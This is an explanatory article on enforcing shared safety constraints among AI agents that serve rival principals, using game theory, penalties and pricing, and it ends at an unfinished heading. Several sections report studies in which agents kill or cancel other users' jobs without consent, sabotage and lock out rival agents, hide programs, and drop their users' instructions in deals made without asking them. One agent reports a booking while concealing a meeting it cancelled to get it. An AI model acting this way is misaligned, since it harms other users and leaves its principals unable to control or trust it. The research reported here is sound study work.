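# Enforcing shared safety constraints among AI agents that serve different principals

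## What is a shared safety constraint, and why do competing principals make it hard to keep?

An AI agent is a system that acts on somebody's behalf, for example by booking appointments, merging code, placing bids or steering a vehicle. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A shared environment is a place or system where agents of different principals affect one another's results, such as a road, a marketplace, a codebase or a clinic's calendar. A shared safety constraint limits what these agents may do, individually or together, so that they don't harm one another or outsiders. Research on enforcing such limits comes from game theory, law, and a branch of computer science that was studying groups of interacting programs decades before today's language models.

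For example, two rival delivery firms, A and B, might share a warehouse, with each sending a robot into the same narrow aisle, where people also walk. The firms are the principals, the robots are the agents and the aisle is the shared environment. One possible constraint is a speed limit, which each robot can keep or break by itself. Another is that only one robot may be in the aisle at a time. It takes both robots to break this constraint, and a robot can guarantee on its own that it is kept only by staying out of the aisle.

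### The slow/fast game

Suppose each robot can go down the aisle slow or fast, and that the firms' payoffs, in some unit of profit after collisions and delays, are these:

| | B's robot goes slow | B's robot goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A's robot goes slow** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A's robot goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B's robot goes slow, A earns 3 by going slow and 4 by going fast. If B's robot goes fast, A earns 1 by going slow and 2 by going fast. Going fast earns A 1 more in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so both robots go fast and each firm earns 2, although both firms would prefer the 3 they would each earn if both robots went slow.

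A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by departing alone. Fast/fast is the only equilibrium in this game. A robot that slows down alone drops from 2 to 1, while in every other outcome a slow robot gains by speeding up, from 3 to 4 if the other robot is slow and from 1 to 2 if it is fast. Yet both firms do worse under fast/fast than under slow/slow. A promise does not help much on its own, because if A believes B's promise to go slow, A still gets 4 by speeding up instead of 3 by staying slow.

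The cause is an externality, a loss that one party's choice imposes on someone else and that the chooser has no reason to count. When A's robot switches from slow to fast, A gains 1 and B loses 2, whatever the speed of B's robot. The two firms' total falls from 6 to 5 with one fast robot, and to 4 with two. A fine for speeding could change A's calculation if it is large enough given the odds of getting caught.

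The table also leaves out the person walking down the aisle. If the payoff for fast/fast were 3.5 each instead of 2, the firms would have no conflict, but the pedestrian would be in just as much danger. Constraints that protect outsiders can therefore fail even when the principals agree with each other.

### Why aligned agents still speed

Alignment here means that an agent pursues what its principal wants. The robots above are already aligned, and they arrive at 2 because each one serves its own firm without error.

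*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) calls this structure a delegation game. It distinguishes problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where agents work badly together even though each does what its principal wants. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whether the other takes the motorway (3 against 2) or the beach road (6 against 0). Both therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, though they would average 4 if they took different roads.

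How bad can it get? Sourbut and colleagues measure the damage as a fraction:

(best achievable average − average in equilibrium) ÷ (average if everyone got their own best outcome − average if everyone got their own worst)

For the warehouse, this fraction is (3 − 2) ÷ (4 − 1), or one third. If the payoff for slow/slow were 3.9 and the payoff for fast/fast were 1.1, the robots would still speed, for a gain of only 0.1, and the fraction would rise to 2.8 ÷ 3, about 93%. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the fraction can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the agents are perfectly aligned and perfectly capable and there is only one equilibrium.

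Some firms surely do not want to run over pedestrians or wreck a rival's robot, and an agent truly aligned with such a firm would go slow. The payoffs in the table are wrong for those firms. But if safety in the aisle relies on such motives, it depends on the goodwill of every principal who might send a robot in, including the least well-meaning.

Experiments also support this conclusion, though less strongly than the theorem does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes several in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than their individual training would suggest. It acknowledges that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so leftover misalignment could explain the results. That explanation cannot apply to the delegation game, because the proof assumes perfect alignment.

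### One firm's team, and two firms' robots

If a single firm owned both robots, the problem would mostly go away. The firm would compare the totals (6, 5 and 4) and order both robots to go slow. It could still have trouble overseeing them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a supervising agent that hands subtasks to other agents and cannot see everything they know or do. But the firm could rewrite a robot's instructions, read its logs or scrap it.

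Firm A cannot do any of this to Firm B's robot. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, classifies systems mainly by whether this "unilateral reach" is lost. It distinguishes singular governance, where one organisation governs every agent; federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed; and open environments, where no central authority exists. The warehouse could be any of the three, depending on who owns the robots and whether the firms have agreed on rules.

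Principals can also conflict within one organisation. Reid and colleagues note that assistants working for different people in the same organisation already meet in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Their users may want incompatible things, but a manager can settle the conflict. Another solution is a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the principals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found in *Worse Together* that teams with one agent per user did worse for the group than a coordinator did. But rival firms have obvious reasons not to give the same agent access to their order books.

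### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered robots moving on a grid of paths, as in a warehouse, each programmed by a different person. The case was realistic, since a Stanford project planned to fill a building with about a hundred robots that members of the department would program individually. One extreme solution is to have one person program every robot, but nobody could expect that in such a building. The opposite extreme is to let everyone program freely and resolve conflicts as they arise, which could overwhelm a central arbiter with requests or leave the robots negotiating at every step. A middle option is a rule that everyone knows in advance, such as keeping to the right.

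They called such a rule a social law. Formally, it is a set of pairs, each with an action and a condition, and it forbids the action in any state where the condition holds. The aisle's speed limit is the pair (go fast, the robot is in the aisle). A law can be too strict as well as too loose. Their first traffic law sends every robot round one long snaking circuit. This prevents collisions, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach a spot nearby. Their second law requires robots that can sense their neighbours and assumes there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. Under this law, a trip that takes 100 steps on an empty grid takes roughly 300.

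Both guarantees hold "provided that all programmers abide by the law". Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged this condition and ended by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents.

Three years later, Tennenholtz (1998) took up part of that question in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*. He argued that if every agent has a different designer, following some laws may be irrational. He called a law stable if, roughly, no agent can do better by breaking it while the other keeps it. Keeping right is stable, because a robot that drifts left meets oncoming traffic. The speed limit is not stable, because the only law in the slow/fast game that guarantees both firms at least 3 is "both go slow", and a robot that breaks it while the other obeys gets 4. Rewording the law won't fix this. Somebody has to change the game from outside, either by making speeding impossible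 or by adding a penalty larger than the gain.

### Prevention and sanctions

The two basic kinds of enforcement are prevention, which makes the forbidden action impossible, and sanctions, which penalize a violation after somebody has detected it. Researchers in normative multi-agent systems, the field that grew out of social laws, call prevention "regimentation". In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum trace the term to work by Jones and Sergot in 1993.

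Grossi and colleagues use chess to explain the difference between preventing a violation and responding to one afterwards. A chess program does not let a player move a rook like a bishop. At a live tournament a player can make that move, and a referee has to notice and make the player take it back. In the warehouse, prevention could be a control system that caps the motor of any robot in the aisle, and a sanction could be a fine. Prevention often works through a gate, which is a program or institution that checks each action before it takes effect and can block it. An early software framework called AMELI gave every agent a gate called a "governor", which let only permitted actions through.

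Prevention is probably the better choice where it is easy, but it has drawbacks. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that somebody must be able to build the barrier, and that a hard barrier allows no exceptions, even when a driver needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. Similarly, a robot with a capped motor cannot speed up to avoid a falling shelf. Prevention can also cause delays. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making the carrier wait while each customer opens the parcel, as Grossi and colleagues remark, but nobody would want to use it.

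Sanctions leave agents more freedom, but they require more rules. Besides the speed limit, the warehouse now needs a rule about who checks speeds and another about what happens to a speeder. Those rules can be broken too, so there must also be rules for the checkers. Grossi and colleagues thought software institutions could stop after one layer of enforcement rules, because the designer would program the enforcer and could trust it. That assumption is much weaker if one of the competing firms supplied the enforcer.

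The other difficulty is that a sanction only works if it matters to the agent or its principal. Designers of human institutions know roughly how people feel about fines and prison, but agents from different developers may react to a ban or warning in very different ways, or not at all. An agent that can reason about penalties may treat a fine as one more expense.

A written rule can do very little without either kind of enforcement. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets where pairs of AI-run firms chose how much to produce, and compared three set-ups with 90 runs each. Severe collusion appeared in 50% of the runs without governance, and in 5.6% when an outside system watched the market and applied penalties. Adding a prohibition to the agents' instructions without enforcing it brought no reliable improvement.

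### Who does what

Keeping a constraint involves writing the rule, detecting violations, enforcing the rule, and answering for failures. Different parties may do these jobs. In the warehouse, the landlord might write the speed limit and shut the door on offenders, while a camera company detects speeding and nobody has settled who pays an injured pedestrian.

Academic models divide the first three jobs into more roles. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with five. A Detector notices actions that fall under a rule, an Evaluator decides whether each was a violation and what should follow, and an Executor applies the sanction. A Controller then checks whether the sanction had any effect, and a Legislator uses that record to revise the rules. These roles can be given to a central institution, to some agents that police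 the others, or to a part of each agent. The choice matters a good deal when rivals share the aisle, because a robot that reports speeders has something to gain from reporting its competitor.

A gate combines detection and enforcement in one step, before the action happens. The fourth job, which has no counterpart among the five roles, still remains, because people approved the gate and sent the robot that got past it. Reid and colleagues argue that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for what it does, partly because agents come and go, so dismissal and liability do not deter them as they deter people.

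### What "without cooperation" can mean

Claims that a rule will hold "without cooperation" are common in this field, and they can mean quite different things.

In the mildest case, the agent or its principal does not agree to the rule, as when Firm B never signed the aisle code. Whether B signs depends largely on its outside option, meaning what it gets if it refuses. If the landlord controls the only door, refusing means no deliveries, and B will probably sign. On a public road or the open internet, B may lose nothing by staying out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem for traffic, asking whether a navigation app could steer drivers towards routes that are better for everyone while keeping it worthwhile for each driver to take part. An agent can also comply perfectly with a rule that its principal has not agreed to. For example, a robot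 with a capped motor moves slowly whatever its owner thinks of the rule.

An agent may instead accept the rule but withhold information. Economists distinguish two forms of this, as Rauba and colleagues set out. Hidden information (adverse selection) is something the agent knows beforehand and doesn't disclose, such as B's robot having worse brakes than those listed in its paperwork. Hidden action (moral hazard) is conduct that nobody else can observe, such as speeding where there is no camera. A rule that depends on honest reports needs to be incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is each agent's best choice under it. If honesty isn't the best choice, the rule can rely only on what others can measure for themselves.

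The hardest case is an agent that tries to break the rule. It may look for a stretch of aisle the cameras don't cover, enter under another robot's identity, or split a forbidden job into two permitted ones. A fine deters such an agent only if somebody catches it and its principal minds paying. A gate stops it only on routes that pass through the gate.

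## What do agents with different principals do when no rule is enforced?

In 2026 several research groups put AI agents with separate tasks into the same calendar, codebase or computing budget and recorded what they did to one another. The agents killed each other's jobs, fought over a server, crowded onto one road while another was nearly empty, and quite often did nothing. Competing interests explain only some of this behavior.

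### One agent per user against one agent for everyone

The most direct comparison is *Worse Together*, in which Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios where several users want something from one limited resource. The users have no common goal, but their requests leave room for compromise. The researchers ran each scenario with different arrangements of agents. In a peer-to-peer team, every user has an agent and the agents can message each other. A silent team is the same except that the agents can't message each other. A coordinator, by contrast, receives every user's request.

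In 25 of the scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that AI models process and providers bill for. One group of four has a budget of 100 million tokens for 92 jobs that need 288 million. Three scenarios involve four developers who each want a fix merged into the same software before a release deadline, but there are too few test machines to check every fix in time. Another 24 take place in a fully booked clinic, where agents must fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments and then rebook the patients they moved. In the last 25, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has made a special request that affects what the others can have.

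Results for two Claude models were as follows:

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5: team / coordinator | Sonnet 5: team / coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 64% | 12% / 32% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 81% / 92% | 78% / 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 84.3% | 65.3% / 74.2% |
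| Group meal or trip | Special request honoured | 44% / 88% | 37% / 75% |

The teams in the table could talk. In the token budget, teams that could not talk reached only 7% and 2% of the optimum. In the clinic, where agents could read shared notes about patients, being unable to talk did little harm, and Opus 5 teams did better without talking than with it (81.0% against 69.5%).

The gap between the teams and the coordinator varied a lot by model. When the facts that made a patient urgent came in over several phone calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 56.9% of the time and the coordinator 92.6%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 92.8% and 96.8%, so that model's teams struggled mostly with getting information to the right agent. Opus 5 teams mostly failed to act on information they already had. In 80% of the cases they missed when facts were scattered, at least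 one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the morning, but nobody booked the patient in time. The agents often chose a later day rather than displace a routine appointment.

In the token budget, the share of agents that acted at all fell as teams grew from four to sixteen agents, from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Teams also spent tokens on jobs that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues think this fits a team in which no agent takes responsibility for deciding whose work to drop.

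The failures in the group meals were more ordinary, as the agent placing the order often did so before reading a special request it had been sent. In one scenario, Darius, a user with coeliac disease, had left a note asking the team not to spend its $92 budget on a certified gluten-free meal for him, since two plain side dishes would do. An order that followed his note came to $91.90. Across all the meal and trip scenarios, somebody sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed team runs, but the message reached that agent's context (the text the model works from) before it placed the order in only 47–67%.

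### Taking what another task is using

The token-budget agents had tools that could stop any user's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. Another AI model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. Killing a low-value job can raise the group's total even though the job's owner never agreed to it.

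*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents will break another task to complete their own. In each of its 268 cases, an existing task holds something that a new task needs, such as disk space, a file lock or a meeting room. The agent with the new task is technically able to remove the existing one but doesn't have permission to do so. Across 17 models, 44.5% of runs ended with the agent's task done and the existing task broken. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max. One agent, asked to book a room for a client meeting, cancelled another team's recurring meeting to get it and reported only that the booking had gone through.

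The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those runs and in 36.1% of the runs where they did not recognise it. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it in its final message. Adding one sentence that asked the agent to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of successful takeovers only to 38.2%.

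These cases are a stress test, so the 44.5% does not estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. There was also no agent to defend the existing task, which was a running program or a calendar entry.

### Three agents, one backend, three languages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which the agents could respond to each other. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had their own virtual machines and could reach a fourth, which ran a Python backend (the server side of an application). The researchers told each agent to migrate the backend to a different language and did not tell it that the others existed. They did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

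The three instructions were incompatible, and with every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's work, locked each other out and disguised their own programs to protect them.

Anthropic sorted the runs by whether they ended by force (one agent shut the others out), ended by passivity (all but one gave up), ended by truce (all of them agreed to a resolution), or never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a software vendor's commentary, puts the share ended by force at 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6. Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong.

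Some Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that greater capability lets agents take forceful action faster but does not reliably make them better at resolving such conflicts.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to choose the backend language by a tournament, comparing the performance of each version and keeping the winner. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but still favour Rust. It won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded, abandoning their users' instructions.

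This is probably better for the server than four hours of sabotage. But two users asked for something, and their agents bargained it away without consulting them, in a contest whose terms an opponent set. In the language of delegation games, the agents cooperated more, but their principals lost control. Competing firms are unlikely to accept an agent that does this. In many other truces, the agents avoided the problem by cleaning up, explaining the conflict and asking for a human to intervene.

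It is also unclear how far the 98% would apply to groups of different models, since all three agents in every run were the same model. A LessWrong post about the study, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, asks whether the truces emerged on their own or Anthropic trained for them. If training produced them, an agent from a developer that did not train for truces might take the server.

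### Failures without hostility

Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth, and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents set up programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or roughly 20,500 requests per job.

The agents' interests conflicted here, though none was attacking another. An agent that asks once a minute loses its place to one that asks 30 times a second. Reid and colleagues describe the same pattern for shared reservoirs and power lines, where an agent that shows restraint is "quickly out-extracted by counterparties that do not". They conclude that shared governance has to set the limit.

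Other groups of agents did badly when restraint had nothing to do with it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads, day after day. The travel time on a road was

20 + 80 × (share of agents on that road) minutes,

so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When the agents received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, they averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence, warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch. The average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush that never came.

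With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Hardly any agents switched, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the extended runs.

The main results come from GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, it no longer got stuck. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But the newer GPT-6 Luna got stuck at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, so reasoning does not reliably prevent the problem. Groups of 20 people who read the same warning averaged about 62 minutes. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If this holds outside the game, the losses fall on the principals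 who delegate.

The same researchers found similar behaviour with computer servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). One of two servers had failed and recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as down. In a controlled test, agents that had no description of how a server might recover never tried it in 1,152 decisions. After seeing a record of one successful request, nearly all the agents in four of the five models tested chose the recovered server. Nine jobs remained at that point. The recovered server could take six and the other could take two, so splitting the jobs between them could have finished eight. Sending all nine to the recovered server finished six and left the other idle. Each agent had a 6 in 9 chance of a place, but would have been certain of one by switching to the idle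 server.

When each agent got a different random number, with no instruction about how to use it, the average number of finished jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When everyone in a group got the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents kept crowding despite the numbers until they received an explicit rule for using them.

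Mixing models from different developers does not always prevent agents from overloading a shared resource. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that diversity and learning drove overload to near zero when the resource was abundant but made it worse when the resource was scarce, which is when a shared constraint matters most.

### Which failures come from conflicting interests?

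The slow/fast game from the warehouse suggests testing whether an agent would do better for its own principal by moving alone towards what the group needs. In the aisle it would not, since slowing down alone leaves a firm 1 worse off, but on the two roads it would save 69 minutes. So the road agents' separate goals do not explain why they are stuck.

A fine would probably do little here, because the road agents were already spending 69 minutes a day on the crowded road and kept taking it. Changing the information they shared did help. In groups of 20 that otherwise received yesterday's travel times, the average travel time was 71 minutes when nobody was warned, 95 when everybody was warned, and 65 when five agents were warned.

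By the same test, the unread messages and some agents' failure to act are coordination failures. *CLASHarness* (2026) found that in computer-use tasks, even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 failed more than 58% of closing actions, often because they forgot to release a shared lock or hand over a task. This is also a coordination failure, because no one benefits from holding a lock after finishing with it.

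The takeovers in *ClashBench*, the flooded queue and the fight over the backend are conflicts of interest, because in each an agent that holds back may fail its task. Misunderstanding made the backend fight worse, and agents calmed down once they realised that the others were following instructions too, but the backend could still end up in only one language. The token budget is only partly a conflict of interest, because a researcher's agent that refuses to give up tokens is doing its job, but nobody benefits when an agent sits idle.

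Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies, and most of them address coordination:

- **A team lead for the token budget.** This extra agent had no jobs of its own. It either held the only tools that could change jobs or merely gave advice. Every version improved the Claude teams' scores, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight, though the coordinator had no such instruction.
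- **A lead and a priority order for the merge queue.** In the hardest scenario, a lead without guidance made things worse, lowering Opus 5 from 65% to 38%. Giving the lead and the agents the release manager's priority order still left Opus 5 at 45%. When the lead also cut the last fix on the list at the start, the score rose to 95%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order but had no lead reached 97%. The arms that used the order had only five runs each.
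- **Explicit procedures for the clinic.** The most successful instructions told agents to exhaust same-day options before offering anything else, to act on what relatives told them, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both results beat the coordinators, which again had not received the new instructions.
- **Forced reading for group orders.** Letting only a lead check out did about as well as simply running the failed cases again (47.4% against 45.5% for Opus 5). Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of failed Sonnet 5 runs.

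The checkout block is a gate, and it compares well with written rules. The researchers added house rules to the assistants' instructions, including one against changing another person's items without asking. Opus 5 teams then honoured the special request in 58% of runs, up from 44%, but 73% of those runs contained at least one edit that went against the request.

Some of these results may not hold among rivals. In the experiments with a lead for the token budget, every user's request told the agent to go along with the lead's decisions, so every principal had in effect already agreed to them. A competing firm would have to choose to include that instruction. The platform can impose forced reading without such agreement, but an agent can read a rival's objection and carry on. Forced reading would not have stopped an agent that knowingly killed someone else's job.

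The proposals for such conflicts limit what an agent can do. Xie and colleagues recommend quotas, isolation between tasks, and giving agents only the privileges they need. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, suggest allocation caps or priority queues where the agents of well-resourced users monopolise appointments or bidding opportunities.

### Should rivals share a coordinator?

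A coordinator removes several of these problems. It has no peers to message and no rival processes to kill, and it can compare everyone's needs. In the merge queue, the coordinator put 97–100% of pairs of merged fixes in the correct order of value, compared with 19–49% for teams. It can also decide that somebody's fix must wait, which the teams rarely managed in time.

A coordinator looks like the sensible default for colleagues who trust one another. It is far from perfect, as the 64% and 32% in the token budget show. With better instructions, some teams matched or beat the coordinator, so giving each user an agent can also work.

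Rivals have good reasons to refuse a shared coordinator, such as keeping their information private. The coordinator that ordered dinner could read every user's notes, including notes about health. A coordinator for two delivery firms would need to know which of their shipments were urgent, and for whom.

Sharing a coordinator would also require the firms to tell the truth. The researchers wrote the users' requests, and each job's value in the scoring matched the urgency its user described, so no user exaggerated. A coordinator that puts urgent jobs first gives rival firms a reason to call every job urgent, so the 97% agreement with true value is weak evidence of how well it would rank their work. Sharing is even riskier when the firms are competing sellers, because having one agent set all their prices would make them a cartel.

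A plan that raises the firms' total earnings can still leave one of them worse off. Suppose a coordinator in the warehouse gives priority to A's deliveries because they are worth more, so that A earns 5 and B earns 1. The total of 6 is more than the 4 that the firms earn together when both robots speed. But B can earn 2 by sending its own robot, so it will refuse the plan unless A pays it at least 1. A could pay up to 3 without being worse off than before. The firms would need to agree on the sum, and B would need some assurance that A will pay.

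When agents fail only to coordinate, something much simpler than a shared agent may be enough. Ezaki and colleagues propose comparing a coordinating AI with an ordinary scheduler that assigns jobs to servers according to capacity. On the two roads, a scheduler could send even-numbered agents one way and odd-numbered agents the other, without learning anything about their principals. Nobody would have to enforce the assignment, because switching roads would make an agent's trip longer. With 25 agents on each road, the trip takes 60 minutes, and an agent that switched would take 20 + 80 × 26/50 = 61.6 minutes. In the token budget, a scheduler that gives one researcher nothing tonight does need enforcement. That researcher's agent gains by taking tokens anyway, unless something blocks it or imposes a penalty larger than the gain.

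## Can penalties and prices make self-interested agents keep a rule?

A penalty works on a self-interested agent only if the agent expects to lose more by breaking the rule than it gains. In the slow/fast game, speeding gains a firm 1 whatever the other robot does. Suppose that a camera catches a speeding robot with probability p, and that the landlord then charges its firm a fine F. Speeding costs the firm pF on average, so it stops being worthwhile when

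pF > 1.

If the camera catches one speeder in five (p = 0.2), the fine has to be above 5, which is more than either firm can earn on any trip. With a fine of 6, speeding costs 1.2 on average. If B's robot is slow, firm A then gets 3 from going slow and 2.8 from speeding. If B's robot is fast, A gets 1 from going slow and 0.8 from speeding. A therefore does better by going slow in both cases, even if it doesn't trust B or care about the rule.

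### Fines for robots that did nothing wrong

Cameras also make mistakes. Suppose this one reports a slow robot as speeding with probability q = 0.1. Going slow now costs a firm qF on average, so only the difference between the two probabilities deters anyone:

(p − q)F > 1.

The fine has to exceed 10, twice as much as before. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) point out that in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008) survey in *law, public enforcement of*, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. The same is true in the formula, where raising q by 0.05 or lowering p by 0.05 halves the difference between p and q.

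The firms have more reason to object to the wrongful fines, because they pay them even when they comply. With a fine of 11, a firm whose robot always goes slow earns 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, against 1.8 for speeding, so both robots go slow. This makes the aisle safer for pedestrians but leaves both firms slightly poorer than with no rule, when both robots would speed and each firm would earn 2.

### Would the firms join?

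A landlord who controls the only door can impose this scheme on both firms. Suppose instead that the scheme needs both firms' signatures, and without them the firms go back to speeding. Each firm will sign only if complying earns it more than 2, so qF must be below 1. To deter speeding, (p − q)F must also be above 1. Both conditions can hold only if p is more than twice q. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, no fine meets both, and raising the fine only makes joining less attractive. With a better camera that raises p to 0.5 and leaves q at 0.1, any fine between 2.5 and 10 works.

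It is even harder to get firms to join if they can refuse and still use the aisle. A firm that stays out earns 4 by speeding while its rival obeys, so each firm would like the other to sign.

So far the landlord has kept the fines. If each firm's fines go to the other firm instead, a compliant firm pays and receives 1.1 on average, which brings it back to 3. A firm that speeds gets 4 − 2.2 + 1.1 = 2.9, so the fine of 11 still deters speeding, and both firms have a reason to join. If the firms share the fines equally, a speeder gets half of its own fine back, so the fine has to exceed 20 to deter speeding.

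Paying A's fines to B gives B a reason to accuse A, since B profits whenever the landlord fines A. Somebody also has to pay for the camera. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing comparisons of such mechanisms for largely ignoring what the mechanisms cost.

Some evidence on whether AI agents join such schemes voluntarily comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which seven agents at a time played a 15-round game. Each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, and could put up to 20 tokens into its group's common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, a member could also spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1.

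GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 agents chose sanctions at least 97% of the time, o1-preview agents 48% and o1-mini agents 28%. Agents running o3-mini at medium reasoning always chose sanctions, yet contributed only 11 of their 20 tokens on average. The GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 agents almost never punished anyone and mostly gave rewards. These models are all old now, and current reasoning models may not share the reluctance of some early ones to choose sanctions.

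### A limit the firms have to share

A speed limit applies to each robot separately, but other constraints cap a total. Suppose that both firms charge their robots from one line, which can safely carry 10 kilowatts. If A draws x1 and B draws x2, the constraint is

x1 + x2 ≤ 10.

Suppose A draws x1 kilowatts and B draws x2, and the power is worth 8x1 − x1²/2 to A and 6x2 − x2²/2 to B. An extra kilowatt is then worth 8 − x1 to A and 6 − x2 to B, so A wants 8 kilowatts and B wants 6. Together they would draw 14 and overload the line.

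Now add a circuit breaker that refuses any draw beyond the total of 10, and let the firms grab what they can. If A takes 7, B takes the remaining 3. B would like more but can't get it, and A would lose by giving any up. Neither gains by changing its draw, so this is an equilibrium, and so is every other split of the 10 kilowatts that gives A between 4 and 8. Economists call this a generalised Nash equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in a game where one agent's choice limits what the others are able to choose. Some of these splits are better than others:

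| How the firms divide the line | A's value | B's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes all it wants first (8, 2) | 32 | 10 | 42 |
| Best total (6, 4) | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Equal quotas (5, 5) | 27.5 | 17.5 | 45 |
| B takes all it wants first (4, 6) | 24 | 18 | 42 |

J. B. Rosen's 1965 paper on games with shared constraints offers a way to choose among such equilibria. It looks for one where the values to the agents of loosening the limit slightly are in fixed proportions. If the firms count equally, an extra kilowatt must be worth the same to both. With equal quotas, it is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, so A should get more. When A gets 6 kilowatts and B gets 4, an extra kilowatt is worth 2 to each.

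A price of 2 per kilowatt leads to the same split without anybody assigning it. A stops buying at 6 kilowatts and B at 4, because another kilowatt would then be worth only 2 to each of them. But at a price of 1 the firms want 12 kilowatts, which is more than the line can carry, and at 3 they leave 2 kilowatts idle. Where overloading the line would start a fire, removing the breaker and relying on the price would be unwise.

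The firms may not like the price either. A pays 12 and B pays 8, which leaves them with 18 and 8, compared with 27.5 and 17.5 under free equal quotas. If the landlord returns the 20 in equal halves, they have 28 and 18, so each is 0.5 better off than under the quotas. Giving each firm 5 kilowatts and letting B sell one to A for 2 has the same result. Both schemes take extra effort and raise the total only from 45 to 46, so a landlord might reasonably settle for equal quotas.

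Once the firms have reached (6, 4), the landlord could stop charging them. The split remains an equilibrium as long as the breaker works, at least until a robot unplugs and another takes its place. Similarly, in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a planning agent taught other learning agents to cooperate, and in some games they kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planner off. Dropping the speeding fine would not work, because slow/slow is an equilibrium only while the fine is in force.

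### Getting honest answers

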